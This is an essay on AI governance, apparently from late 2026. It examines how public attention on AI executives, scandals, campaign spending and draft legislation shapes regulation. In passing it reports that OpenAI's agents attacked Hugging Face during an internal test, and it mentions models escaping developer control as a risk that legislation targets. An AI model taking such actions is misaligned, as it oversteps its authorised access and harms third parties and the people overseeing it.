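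By August 2026, the growing opposition to data centres seemed to be focusing on Sam Altman. *Data Center Backlash Has Officially Rattled Sam Altman* (Tangermann, 2026) called him "public enemy number one". Altman's fame may not have brought anyone into the campaign, since people who live beside a building site or expect higher electricity bills already have reason to object. But campaigners who concentrate on the best-known person may neglect companies that are building just as much. Amazon is one of the biggest builders, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, is much less famous.

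Blaming a leader can also distract people from the cause of a problem. Someone who blamed Anthropic's break-ins on Amodei's character would have had no reason to ask about Irregular, the contractor whose mistake also affected Meta and Google.

Culpepper's claim about individual leaders has less experimental support than his claims about scandals, because neither the bank experiment nor the Cambridge Analytica experiment tested whether naming a leader made readers angrier.

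### When the leader divides the public

Culpepper accepts that personal blame can backfire when a leader is politically divisive. His example is Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Culpepper told Gultasli that left and right disagreed about the collapse partly because many people saw Bankman-Fried as a major Democratic donor, although he also gave money to Republicans. Culpepper thinks this is why Americans now divide by party over cryptocurrency rules, even though few know how cryptocurrency works. A court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison, but politicians still disagree about what the rules should be.

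Musk ought to have the same effect, since he spent more than $250 million helping to elect Donald Trump in 2024 and then led the administration's drive to cut federal spending. In a Pew survey in February 2025, about three-quarters of Republicans viewed him favourably, while 85% of Democrats viewed him unfavourably. Most people in both parties disliked Mark Zuckerberg. If Culpepper is right, a scandal at Musk's company xAI should split the public more than a similar one at Meta.

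Car buyers responded to Musk along party lines. Economists at Yale estimated in 2025 that his political activity had reduced Tesla's American sales by more than a million cars since late 2022, mostly in Democratic areas, and that rival electric carmakers had benefited. But those buyers were punishing Musk for his politics, which is different from demanding rules for his company.

A scandal at xAI itself tested the idea more directly. Around the start of 2026, people used its chatbot, Grok, to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and some of children, and posted them on Musk's social network, X. Attorneys general from both parties demanded that xAI stop it, and the Senate passed without objection a bill to let victims sue the people who made such images. Regulators in Britain and the EU opened investigations.

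In 2025, the two parties had agreed to pass a law against publishing such images. That agreement probably mattered more than anyone's opinion of Musk. In an xAI scandal over a less settled subject, such as political bias in Grok's answers, Musk's reputation might well divide the parties. The Grok case shows how officials reacted, but no comparable experiment has measured how voters react.

### What happens to admired chief executives

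Admiration could weaken accountability if it makes people reluctant to question a leader. The best evidence comes from American companies in general. *Superstar CEOs* (Malmendier and Tate, 2009) examines what happened after chief executives won prestigious awards, many of them from business magazines.

Malmendier and Tate estimated each chief executive's chance of winning a magazine award from facts such as the company's size and recent share returns. They then compared each winner with someone who had been about as likely to win but had not. Simply comparing the years before and after an award would be misleading, because magazines honour people whose companies have just done exceptionally well, and an ordinary year tends to follow an exceptional one anyway.

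Share returns at the winners' companies were roughly 15% to 26% lower over the next three years. The winners' pay nevertheless rose, including relative to other executives at the same company. They spent more time on outside activities, such as writing books and sitting on other boards, and their companies were more likely to massage their reported earnings. These patterns were strongest at companies with weak governance, which suggests that a board and shareholders with real power can limit the harm. Matching cannot rule out every other explanation. The magazines may, for example, have favoured executives who were already more interested in publicity than in their companies.

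These findings may not apply to founders whose special voting rights protect them from shareholders, as Zuckerberg's do at Meta and, in a different form, the founders' do at Anthropic. Such rights look like an extreme case of weak governance, but the standard governance index that Malmendier and Tate used excludes companies with special voting shares. The findings on pay probably apply least, because a founder with a large stake has more to lose from a falling share price than to gain from a higher salary.

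The finding on earnings is more worrying. An admired leader who feels pressure to live up to a reputation for caution might present safety results as favourably as the award winners presented their profits. Outsiders would find this harder to detect, because auditors have long-established standards for checking profits but nothing comparable for safety tests. However, the study measured harm to shareholders. If fame distracted a leader and slowed the company down, investors would lose money, but some people who worry about AI would welcome the slowdown.

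Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and can still replace him, although Alphabet's founders hold a majority of its votes.

### How senators have treated Altman

When Altman testified in the Senate in May 2023, he was new to most of the public, and members of Congress were eager to meet him. About 60 House members had dinner with him the evening before, and Mike Johnson, now the Speaker, was one of the hosts. At the hearing, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run the licensing agency he was proposing. Altman said he loved his current job. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, said afterwards that the difference between Altman and other technology chiefs was "night and day".

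Altman told the senators that he had no equity in OpenAI, which made his advice seem disinterested, and Kennedy joked that Altman needed a lawyer or an agent. Altman later acknowledged that he had held a small indirect stake through an investment fund. The stake was probably trivial to him, but a less friendly and more suspicious committee would have asked whether he stood to gain in other ways.

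Three years later, Blumenthal complained to OpenAI about reported limits on outside auditing. This is better evidence of a change in mood than a comparison between hearings, because the senator and the company are the same. The change is still hard to attribute to public attention, since OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face by then.

Altman also kept his access to legislators. He and the head of Nvidia were due to meet Senator Mark Warner within days of OpenAI's disclosure, according to *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such a meeting lets a senator ask detailed questions, but the public cannot judge the answers.

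### "Who elected you?"

In November 2025 Anderson Cooper of CBS's *60 Minutes* asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman to make decisions that would change society. "No one," Amodei said. "Honestly, no one." He added that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and people making these decisions, and that this was one reason he had always supported regulation.

Nobody elects the heads of carmakers or drug companies. People accept this because elected governments decide what those companies may sell. Amodei was in effect conceding that governments had not yet set such limits for frontier AI. His concession is close to Abiri's argument that nobody authorised the developers' power.

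Amodei's admission created very little accountability. Anthropic did not have to change who made its decisions, and viewers who disliked his answer could not remove him. His candour may even have made people trust him more, and so feel less need to check what the company does.

If Anthropic later opposes a reasonable law, the law's supporters could quote its chief executive's words from the exchange against the company. But that would embarrass him only if he changed his position, and he has continued to call for legislation.

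Since 2002, American law has required the chief executives of listed companies to certify their financial reports personally, and one who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison. Amodei will have this duty once Anthropic's shares are listed, but it covers the company's finances, not matters such as the safety of its models.

British regulators require each bank to tell them which senior manager is responsible for each part of its business, and they can fine that manager for misconduct. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the head of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. An equivalent rule could make one executive at each frontier developer responsible for containing models during tests. The regulator could then question and punish that person whether or not the public had heard of them, and a company could not protect its real decision-makers by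 letting a famous leader take the blame.

### Jensen Huang's fall and return

Nvidia supplies the chips that most frontier developers depend on. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his job and regained it within eleven days in November 2026, largely because of attention to him personally.

*The New York Times* reported in late October that American intelligence agencies had found that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's CEO, was close to Alice Huang, an unrelated businesswoman, and had concluded that she was passing information to Beijing. China denies the spying allegations. Alice Huang was a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of illegally shipping Nvidia's chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. On 8 November, after the paper reported that the two had had an affair, Jensen Huang apologised to his staff. Nvidia began an investigation and said he would stay. Reports of another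 affair, with an executive who worked directly under him, followed on 11 November (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO*). He resigned the next day.

Huang kept his job through several days of reports about national security, then left within a day of a report about a relationship with a subordinate. One likely reason is that boards are used to dealing with such relationships, while a suspected foreign intelligence operation takes months to investigate. The scandal had also been building, so the second report may only have added to the pressure on him to leave.

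On 17 November Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, told investors that the company did not intend to bring Huang back. Trump spent that week arguing publicly for Huang's return, according to Mollman's *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*. On 22 November Trump joined a board meeting by telephone, and the next day the directors announced that they had voted unanimously to reinstate Huang. Nvidia, which had not finished its own investigation, said the board was satisfied with his candour and, after hearing from "senior levels of the United States government", was confident that he posed no security risk.

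Basu (2026) reports in *Nvidia's one-man board* that Nvidia's shares rose by nearly 31% that day, gaining much more than they had lost on the day Huang resigned. Investors evidently thought Huang extremely valuable, though they may also have been relieved that the government was so committed to the company. Either way, a board that removes such a leader will probably cost its shareholders a great deal of money. Gioino (2026) reports in *'Totally involved'* that when Trump was asked whether the fall in the shares had influenced him, he said "Probably so", but that the long term mattered more.

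So some of the pressure on the board came from a politician with no formal role in the company. The law professor Jeffrey Gordon calls this "Presidentialism" in The Business Times' *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang's backers* (2026), which argues that chief executives close to Trump can escape their boards' oversight. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Trump says he talked Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang*, discusses the case alongside Trump's interventions at Intel and U.S. Steel. In 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his links to China, then praised him after a meeting. A leader in this position has a strong reason to please the president, whose concerns may be quite different from the public's.

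OpenAI's board had a similar experience in November 2023, although no president intervened. It dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Both boards had the legal power to dismiss their chief executive, but too many influential people thought the company could not do without him.

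Scrutiny of Huang and Nvidia continued after his return. Nvidia has set up a committee of independent directors on national security and export controls, and is looking for a chief compliance officer. House members questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and he testified in the Senate two days later. He said he believed that computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China, but maintained that the company had obeyed the law (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

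The Senate committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, told Huang that he could join "the cleanup crew or the coverup crew" and demanded that Nvidia preserve its records. Some members accused Huang of lying about sales to China, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*. The senators had specific allegations against him, unlike those who questioned Altman in 2023. Huang's closeness to Trump did not split them by party, probably because both parties already wanted to keep advanced chips from China.

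Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, tried to move the hearing away from the private life of Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang. "The main questions here are not about who Mr. Huang slept with," she said (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She wanted to know why the government had let Nvidia sell chips to China. The committee has also authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he fails to appear on 17 December.

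This supports Culpepper's view that a familiar face can draw attention to a difficult subject. Export controls are technical, but millions of people heard about them because of an affair with a suspected spy. Scott said, however, that members of both parties had been raising concerns about smuggling for months, so the scandal alone did not put the subject on the agenda. If Congress tightens the controls or the Commerce Department enforces them better, the attention to Huang will have led to more than a dramatic hearing.

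### Threats against leaders and their staff

On 10 April 2026, a man threw an incendiary device at Altman's house in San Francisco, according to the authorities. They charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. Officers said they found a manifesto that advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors. New details about the defendant's mental health emerged at a court appearance in July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court* (2026). It would therefore be rash to treat the attack as a simple result of public criticism.

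Five days later, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that a senior executive was "going to be killed" (Ellis, Elinson and Li, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, 2026). That month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened the children of its employees. San Francisco police have responded to several threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of those employees have no say in what the companies release, and few can afford bodyguards. The companies are spending millions of dollars to protect their executives, according to Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026).

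Threats could make developers less open. Leaders might avoid public meetings, and companies might stop naming the people responsible for safety decisions, making it harder for a committee or a reporter to know whom to question. Ellis and colleagues found that executives were reconsidering how they talk about their products, but they could adopt a more reassuring tone without sharing less information. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all publicly supported a slowdown in September, months after the attack, so the best-known leaders are still speaking publicly. Any loss of openness is more likely among ordinary researchers, who may decide that signing an open letter or speaking to a journalist under their own name is no longer worth the risk.

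## How companies use public attention to shape the rules

Fame has brought the heads of AI companies threats, but it also gets their views heard. When Dario Amodei publishes an essay on AI policy, newspapers report it within hours and rival chief executives reply the same day. This leads to an objection that nearly reverses Culpepper and Lee's argument, which is that public attention may bring rules sooner, but the companies the public knows best will decide what the rules contain.

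Suppose voters are alarmed about AI and want Congress to act, but few members understand the subject. They need a bill quickly, and the developers employ people who can write one. A company that has warned of the dangers for years also seems more trustworthy than one that denies them. The resulting law may mostly require what the leading companies already do, leave out what would cost them most, and burden competitors that would find it harder to comply. In Culpepper and Lee's terms, a company that helps write the law in this way has become the policy entrepreneur.

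Anthropic openly pursues part of this strategy. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes the company's long-standing theory that leading on AI earns it access to policymakers in Washington, where it can argue for rules that match the risks. Critics worry about what else the company will use that access to ask for.

### What regulatory capture means

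Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. The best-known version of the idea comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. One of his examples was the weight limits that American states set for lorries, which protected railways from competition.

Some definitions of regulatory capture are too broad to be useful here. One legal scholar calls a regulator captured if it consistently adopts the policies that regulated companies favour, which would include a regulator whose policies the public also wanted. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) add the condition that the industry must put private welfare ahead of public welfare. This test is better but harder to apply, because it requires judging what rules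 the public would otherwise have had.

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences American rules. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials work on. For example, if a developer talks constantly about engineered viruses, officials may pass a law about them and neglect copyright. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned information management, or control over what officials learn. Seven mentioned influence over the media, and seven mentioned status, meaning that an official who admires a company may defer to it without being asked.

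Public attention helps companies more through some of these routes than others. A famous chief executive can set the agenda more easily, and attention adds to the status that made senators so friendly to Sam Altman in 2023. Lobbyists' private meetings and a company's control over its own test results depend much less on fame. Attention weakens those two routes only when somebody finds out what happened in a meeting or what the company left out of its results.

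The numbers count how many experts mentioned each route and don't measure how well it works. The experts mostly feared that capture would leave the United States with no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Only the last of these resembles the later complaint that Anthropic wants rules its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

### What news reports can show

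In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 tactics, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what a technology can do, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Of these, 25 came from an existing collection of articles about regulatory capture, and 75 were Reuters reports from the months around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Two researchers read each article separately and then settled their differences. They recorded 249 instances, with at least one in 64 of the 75 Reuters articles.

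Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether any tactic changed a rule, so the 64 cases do not show that companies captured the rules 64 times. The list of tactics includes conduct that influences no regulator. Two of the most common entries were disregarding existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy, and misinterpreting them. The researchers also found the tactics hard to identify. Before discussing an article, the two readers had recorded exactly the same tactics in 21 cases and had none in common in 35.

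The researchers found lobbying in 40% of the articles they collected themselves but in only 3% of the Reuters articles. Technology companies lobbied hard throughout the EU's negotiations, so the 3% mainly reflects how seldom everyday news coverage reports lobbying. News articles are a better source for what companies do in public than for lobbying.

All the Reuters articles also came from periods when AI policy was in the news, so the study cannot compare companies' influence during those periods with their influence at quieter times. The average number of tactics per article rose from about two around the first two summits to about three around the French summit. This may be because companies became more aggressive or because reporters became more critical of them.

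Birhane and colleagues studied articles published up to March 2025, when most of the industry's public arguments were against regulation. They identified 11 recurring arguments. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, and none was that AI is too dangerous to leave unregulated. The study therefore provides little evidence about companies that ask for rules, as the heads of the leading developers have since done.

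### Lobbyists and campaign money

Public Citizen, an American consumer group, counted 3,410 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, up from 1,552 the year before. About a fifth of them worked for the technology industry. Many of the rest represented businesses that use AI, whose interests can differ from those of developers. The count treats someone who raised AI once the same as someone who worked on it all year, so it is better evidence of how many businesses took an interest than of how much pressure they applied.

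Developers and their investors also spent heavily on opposing sides of the 2026 elections through super PACs, campaign groups that may spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker that puts AI groups' spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife have also given large sums. Anthropic is a major backer of the rival network, Public First, which campaigns for stricter safeguards.

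Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight over Alex Bores, the co-author of New York's RAISE Act. In a Democratic primary in June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so his defeat did not give Leading the Future a nominee opposed to AI rules.

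Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race in the general election was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Hashim judged after the election that the industry's groups had done badly and the pro-safety groups well.

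Counting winners is a poor way to measure what the money achieved, because Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, where its candidates would probably have won anyway. A donor may still benefit from backing them, because a new member of Congress may be grateful, or may avoid angering a group that could fund an opponent next time.

Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and publicity may have made the spending counterproductive by giving candidates like Andrews something to attack. But her race doesn't clearly show this, because her nickname for Graham was about data centres, which voters already disliked, and Republicans were losing almost everywhere. If voters resented the industry's spending, Bores might have been expected to benefit, but he lost. A fair test would show voters the same advertisement, tell only some of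 them who paid for it, and compare the two groups' reactions.

The cryptocurrency industry did better with a similar method. Its group Fairshake spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections, when few voters cared about cryptocurrency, and nearly all the candidates it supported won. In 2025 Congress passed a law the industry wanted on dollar-backed digital coins, while Leading the Future has not obtained the national law it wants. This contrast fits the theory of quiet politics, but Leading the Future also faced opposition funded by Anthropic, and preemption threatened the states' powers in a way that the digital coin law did not.

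### Anthropic's proposals in private and in public

Until 2026, Anthropic mainly asked governments for transparency laws, export controls on chips and better data on jobs. In June, Amodei (2026) explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that such measures were not enough but had "felt like all that was possible". On 12 September he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers must slow the growth of their models' capabilities.

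Other AI leaders supported Dario Amodei within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Berkowitz suggests they also had a selfish reason. Publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms, when Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal.

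Even people who wanted regulation doubted that these companies should design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also called for rules but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write them.

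A month later, *Politico* reported on a confidential draft bill it had obtained, which Anthropic had been proposing to legislators. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would have overridden some state laws and let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

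Hashim called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte's bill, and argued that the draft might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in limiting the government's power to stop models. It also had some justification, because June's export-control directive had forced it to switch off two models and gave no detailed explanation.

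The rule on paying evaluators has an awkward precedent in credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate the bonds the banks were selling. The fee did not formally depend on the rating, but a bank that disliked one agency's approach could take its next bond to another agency, which gave agencies a reason to be lenient. An AI evaluator that hoped to be hired again would have a similar reason.

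AI safety campaigners were furious. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic soon promised changes. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that was stricter than the draft on several points. Under his outline, the government should be able to block models that pose an "unacceptable risk", both before release and during training or internal use. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

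Anthropic asked for more regulation in public than it had in private, which suggests that exposure changed its position, but the Democrats had also won Congress in between. A company that expected a tougher law anyway had less reason to defend a weak one, and the October draft may have been an attempt to find terms that a Republican Congress would pass. An essay is also less precise than a bill. Once lawyers define "unacceptable", it could come to mean something close to the October standard, and few voters would notice.

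The companies' influence has not brought legislation quickly. VandeHei and Allen (2026) observe in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Congress had passed no new law eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. On the day his second essay appeared, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's proposal for a global agreement.

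### Who would bear the cost of Amodei's plan

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the November plan "regulatory capture". He argues that rules impose fixed costs, which large developers can afford and start-ups can't. Whether he is right depends on the provision. The table compares the plan's five parts and includes Lifland's response from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a pause in AI research and thinks Amodei is moving far too slowly.

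| Provision | Who bears the cost | Effect on smaller rivals | Lifland's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments before training and internal use, with public reports of serious incidents | Every developer the law covers | Heavy if the law covers small companies | Supports it |
| Compulsory outside testing, with government power to block a model | Testers' funders, and any developer whose model the government blocks | A delay could ruin a company with one product | Supports it, but expects disputed judgements |
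| Evaluators inside each company, with roughly an employee's access | Every covered developer, though Anthropic has already begun | Hard for a company with few staff | Supports it |
| A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next | Mainly the developers in the lead | Small, and it could help them catch up | Wants a longer wait |
| Limits on training or using models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities | Developers that reach the limits first | Depends on where the limits are | Prefers caps on computing power for AI research |

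Sacks's argument applies best to requirements for assessments, testing and evaluators. If compliance cost $10 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue, while one with $50 million would spend 20%. Anthropic would also gain an advantage if every developer had to let evaluators work inside the company, because it has already started doing this and its rivals would have to catch up.

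Amodei responds that the law should apply only to companies at or near the frontier (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*). The law's reach would then depend largely on how it identifies those companies. The October draft set the threshold at 10²⁵ computing operations in training. Sacks objects that this is about a hundredth of what leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

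A rough calculation supports his concern about start-ups. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would take about 2.8 million hours to perform 10²⁵ operations. Renting that much chip time at $4 an hour would cost about $11 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. As chips improve, the price will fall and the law will cover more companies.

Raising the training-compute threshold to 10²⁷ operations would spare start-ups for now, but the law could miss a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to stay below it. Congress could instead use a revenue threshold, as California does in SB 53, which reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a developer at that cutoff, a hypothetical $10 million cost would be 2% of revenue.

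Sacks might accept rules that exempt small developers. In October he wrote that some of Anthropic's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The remaining disagreement would then be about smaller models. VandeHei and Allen note that these also worry safety advocates, especially models that people can download and alter. Exempting small developers makes regulatory capture less likely but leaves the risks from their models to other laws.

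The waiting period fits Sacks's accusation less well, because it mainly holds back the developer with the strongest model. A developer further behind could keep using its own models to improve the next ones while the leader waited. Still, the leading companies might welcome a shared delay because each could spend less on the race without falling behind the others, much as oil producers can gain by agreeing to pump less.

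Lifland's group estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which the group thinks would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept it up. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found the 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless.

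### Whether a company's support counts against a rule

Lifland has no stake in Anthropic's market position, yet he supports most of the policies that Sacks calls regulatory capture. A company can want a rule that is also good for the public, as DuPont did when it backed limits on ozone-destroying chemicals.

The economist Bruce Yandle described this kind of alliance in 1983. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the shops were shut. Neither the Baptists' sincerity nor the bootleggers' profits showed whether the laws were good. Similarly, the support of independent campaigners cannot settle whether Amodei's plan is in the public interest.

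When a company supports a rule, it is useful to look at what the company changes in it. In 1906 the large American meat-packers accepted federal inspection after Congress agreed that taxpayers would pay for it and dropped a requirement to put dates on cans. The public got inspected meat, and the packers avoided two costs. By the same reasoning, the provisions of an AI law that deserve the most suspicion are those that decide who pays the evaluators, which state laws it overrides and when the government may block a model. Anthropic's private draft favoured the company on all three points.

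Amodei opposes letting compliance with the new rules shield companies from lawsuits. This is evidence in Anthropic's favour, because a company that wanted the rules to protect it would ask for such a shield. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks would rather rely on product liability than have the government approve models. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and Anthropic would be subject to both.

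In September, Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they refused, people would know they were only seeking regulatory capture. Besides the 14-day wait, Anthropic has since delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, paused the general release of new frontier models, and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, according to Parekh. These steps burden Anthropic itself, which is some evidence against the idea that it only wants to burden others. However, Amodei describes them as experiments, and Lifland's group estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

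Campaign donations are another way to compare what companies say with what they want. Anthropic has backed a group that supports stronger safeguards, consistent with its public position. OpenAI's Brockman has called for shared limits on advanced AI but remains one of the biggest donors to Leading the Future, a network that wants light regulation. He may have changed his mind after the network had spent most of the money. If he means what he wrote in November, he could ask it to support a binding law with its remaining $20 million or so.

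Congress could test Anthropic's motives more directly by changing the parts of the plan that favour it. Legislators could exempt small developers, have the government choose the evaluators at the companies' expense, and leave stricter state laws in force. A company that sincerely wanted the rules for safety should still support the bill, even if it disliked some of the amendments. Sacks's explanation would be much more plausible if Anthropic lobbied against the amended bill.

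## When attention produces imprecise or politically motivated rules

Keeping companies from writing an AI law would not guarantee a good one, because voters and politicians can get it wrong without their help. Many people who want AI regulated assume that their chances improve as the public cares more about the subject. Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, an essay from April 2026, argues that attention makes AI policy more volatile and less precise, and that the extra political force is rarely worth it. The argument has four steps:

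1. Once some aspect of AI becomes salient, politicians and voters attach it to grievances they already have.
2. Policy then depends on how strong those grievances are, and much less on what AI is doing or which rules would help.
3. Frontier safety needs precise rules, and an imprecise one can do more harm than good.
4. Experts, companies and legislators should therefore settle frontier safety out of the spotlight while they still can.

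Leicht makes exceptions for large-scale redistribution to people who lose their jobs, which could never pass quietly, and for blocking policies, where attention also works well. The coalition that defeated federal preemption of state AI laws ranged from Nashville musicians to guests on Steve Bannon's programme, and its members only had to agree that they opposed preemption. They have found it much harder to agree on what Congress should do instead.

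### Whether AI policy follows other grievances

Some politicians seem to be extending their older criticisms of corporations to AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has campaigned against corporate power for decades, now wants to pause AI, and Senator Josh Hawley, a longstanding critic of the large technology companies, attacks AI developers. After the midterms, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) wrote in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that AI had probably touched on the issues that did decide votes, including the economy and a sense that the government serves the wealthy.

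Some campaigners deliberately link AI safety to left-wing populism. The former manager of Zohran Mamdani's campaign for mayor of New York, who now advises an AI campaign group, argues that AI safety is the same kind of fight against corporate power that the populist left has always fought (themayadecline, 2026, *I was Zohran's campaign manager*).

People who connect AI to an older grievance can be right. Amodei himself shares Sanders's worry about a few companies making decisions for everyone. The problem comes when this connection leads to a rule that satisfies the old grievance but does little about the new danger.

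The midterms are good evidence for the second step, if Hashim is right that strict AI laws are now much more likely even though AI decided few votes. Advocates of regulation could lose that advantage for reasons that have as little to do with AI.

Quiet policymaking can be just as haphazard, though, as Leicht's own account of the government's 2026 checks on new models shows. In ChinaTalk's August interview *How AI becomes a political crisis*, Leicht complained that the checks were designed almost entirely around hacking because a model that was good at hacking happened to prompt them. Giving defenders early access to such a model lets them repair software before attackers can use the model. Early access would do little about a model that could design new pathogens, since nobody can stockpile a vaccine against each one. Leicht also said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became closely involved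 only because frightened banks had contacted the Treasury.

Hardly any voters had a part in those decisions, yet the decisions still depended on chance and on who was in the room. Leicht blames this on years of neglect, which left the government without the staff or expertise for a measured response. If so, officials' preparation matters most, and they can fail to prepare whether or not the public is watching.

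### The bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez

Leicht's main example of an imprecise rule is the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced on 25 March 2026. In the announcement, Sanders objected to a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" deciding the future of the economy and democracy (Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). When Ocasio-Cortez announced the House version in June, she also mentioned surveillance by immigration officers and sexual deepfakes (Ocasio-Cortez's House office, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

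The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress had passed laws meeting a list of conditions. Those laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, share the companies' wealth with the public, and ensure that new data centres did not raise electricity bills or harm the environment. They would also have to give communities a veto over construction, end subsidies, and require the sites to create union jobs. The United States would not export AI chips to other countries until they adopted comparable laws.

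The bill has a large gap as a safety measure. It halts construction but not training, so a developer could keep making more powerful models in its existing data centres. Its approval requirement applies only before release, so it would not have covered the internal test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Leicht told ChinaTalk that hasty safety rules tend to have this fault. By burdening public releases, they encourage companies to keep their strongest models for internal use, where someone could steal them or the company could lose control of them.

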